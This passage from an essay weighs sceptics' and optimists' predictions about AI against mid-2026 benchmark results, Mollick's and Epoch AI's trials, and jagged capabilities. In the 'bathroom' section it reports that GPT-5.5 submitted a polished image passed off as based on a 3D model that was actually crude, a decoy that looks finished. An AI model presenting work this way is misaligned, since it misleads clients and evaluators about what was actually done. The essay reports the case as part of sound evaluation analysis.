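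The rise came from changes in the test setup as well as from better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 or $150 per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The results are therefore higher than a model would achieve without this help, by an amount nobody has published. They are still a fair measure of whether machines can do the work, since a business could arrange the same help.

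A sceptic can also object that the index has become a target, because companies now advertise their scores and may be training their models on many similar projects. But the test projects are private, so a model trained on other floor plans still has to draw one it hasn't seen. If training enables it to do that, it has learned the skill the index measures. Leaked solutions would be a more serious problem, and regularly adding new private projects would help rule them out.

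The rise counts against any prediction that machines would stay near the bottom on unfamiliar professional work. It counts less against the prediction about conversation. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, so an agent could score 100% and still be a poor tutor or project manager. They also excluded work that evaluators could not easily judge through a web page.

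### A good picture of a bad bathroom

A failure from mid-2026 fits the description of a decoy almost exactly. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to be based on a three-dimensional model, but anyone who opened the model file could see that the model was crude and misshapen.

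The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent, tuned on earlier models, as the judge. The agent estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9% of projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, while human judges put the figures at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, but it greatly overestimated the newest ones. Van Rooij and colleagues were right here that closer inspection makes AI work look worse. But the scores of 15.8% and 41.3% rose even though they already include close inspection.

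How hard a task is for a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Models tested in mid-2026 were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Machines took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, yet they could not reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game. If learning is intractable, as one of the arguments claims, machines should have more trouble as situations grow more complicated. The flat success rate is mild evidence against that, though the hours a job takes are only a rough measure of its complexity.

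Mitchell calls this uneven profile "jagged intelligence". A person who can do advanced algebra can almost certainly add up a shopping bill, but the same inference is risky for a machine. It is also risky to assume that a machine that can do one task can do a whole job, so optimists' predictions need checking against events too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years. Mitchell notes that there is now a shortage of radiologists, whose work includes much more than classifying images.

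By late 2026, AI systems had different gaps in their abilities. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that controlled the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt. This is hard to explain as memory and looks much like coping with a new problem.

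The model did less well when Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked for a website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model corrected each fault within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He found no major factual errors and thought the remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgment. He wasn't sure whether the cause was the model's poor judgment or his own unclear instructions.

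Epoch AI's staff found a similar gap when they gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save a colleague a morning's work, but that doesn't mean it can do two-thirds of the job unaided.

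These weaknesses fit the pattern that machines improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result. No program can quickly and reliably tell whether a website is dull. Mitchell quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that the easiest tasks to measure are the least like complex professional work. This helps explain how AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported, in the same month that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But scores have also risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on people's judgment, so the gap is not fixed.

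### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Dreyfus, who died in 2017, left a fairly clear test for his main claim. A program that followed hand-written rules and understood everyday life would have refuted it, and nobody built one. A large model's success at translation need not count as a refutation, because the claim was about programs with hand-written rules. A network with no body that learned new things as readily as a person would have counted against his later view.

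For Landgrebe and Smith, the decisive test is whether a machine can respond well to new situations without preparation. They predict that machines will fail if researchers keep renewing the test material, withhold it from training and prevent developers from optimising for it. They think this failure is already obvious from an Apple study in which models' accuracy collapsed as puzzles grew larger. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of 15 discs between pegs takes at least 32,767 moves. Critics replied that some models did not have room to write out that many moves, which is a different weakness from being unable to cope with novelty.

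In the same paper that proposes this test, they say they are confident that nobody can design an evaluation that detects lasting reliability without becoming a target for optimisation. If they are right, nobody can run the test on which their prediction depends. Whenever a machine did well, they could reply that its makers had optimised for the test. To make the prediction checkable, they would have to name an acceptable test before anyone knew the result.

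Van Rooij and colleagues also leave themselves a way to dismiss contrary evidence. They write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This is sensible advice to researchers, but as a rule for interpreting results it makes every success evidence of a bad test. They could avoid this by saying in advance which test of language or reasoning would be critical enough, how many people would take it alongside the machine, and how large a difference between the two would count. A flaw in their proof would leave the theorem unsupported without showing that it is false, and the prediction about errors might still come true.

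Other predictions contain conditions that current systems no longer meet. In 2022 Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Companies now also train models on images and reward them for completing tasks. If such a model reached human level, it would not refute this prediction, because it would not have learned from language alone. But anyone who had quoted LeCun and Browning as saying that no successor to ChatGPT would ever reach human level would be wrong.

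Both sides now use "intelligence" in a slightly different sense. Landgrebe and Smith have kept their definition, but the second edition of their book adds material on practical intelligence, the skill that guides much of what people do without conscious thought. They say that suitable training data for it could never exist. This addition makes language less central to the dispute than it was in 2022 and gives them a new prediction that robots could test. In Anthropic's results for a simulated robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between two successive models, though handling simulated objects is easier than clearing a real kitchen table.

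Enthusiasts, by contrast, have narrowed the range of work that AI must be able to do. Simon's 1965 prediction covered any work a person could do. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer", and he explicitly excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. A machine could meet it without being able to calm an angry customer, which is cognitive work that many people do every day.
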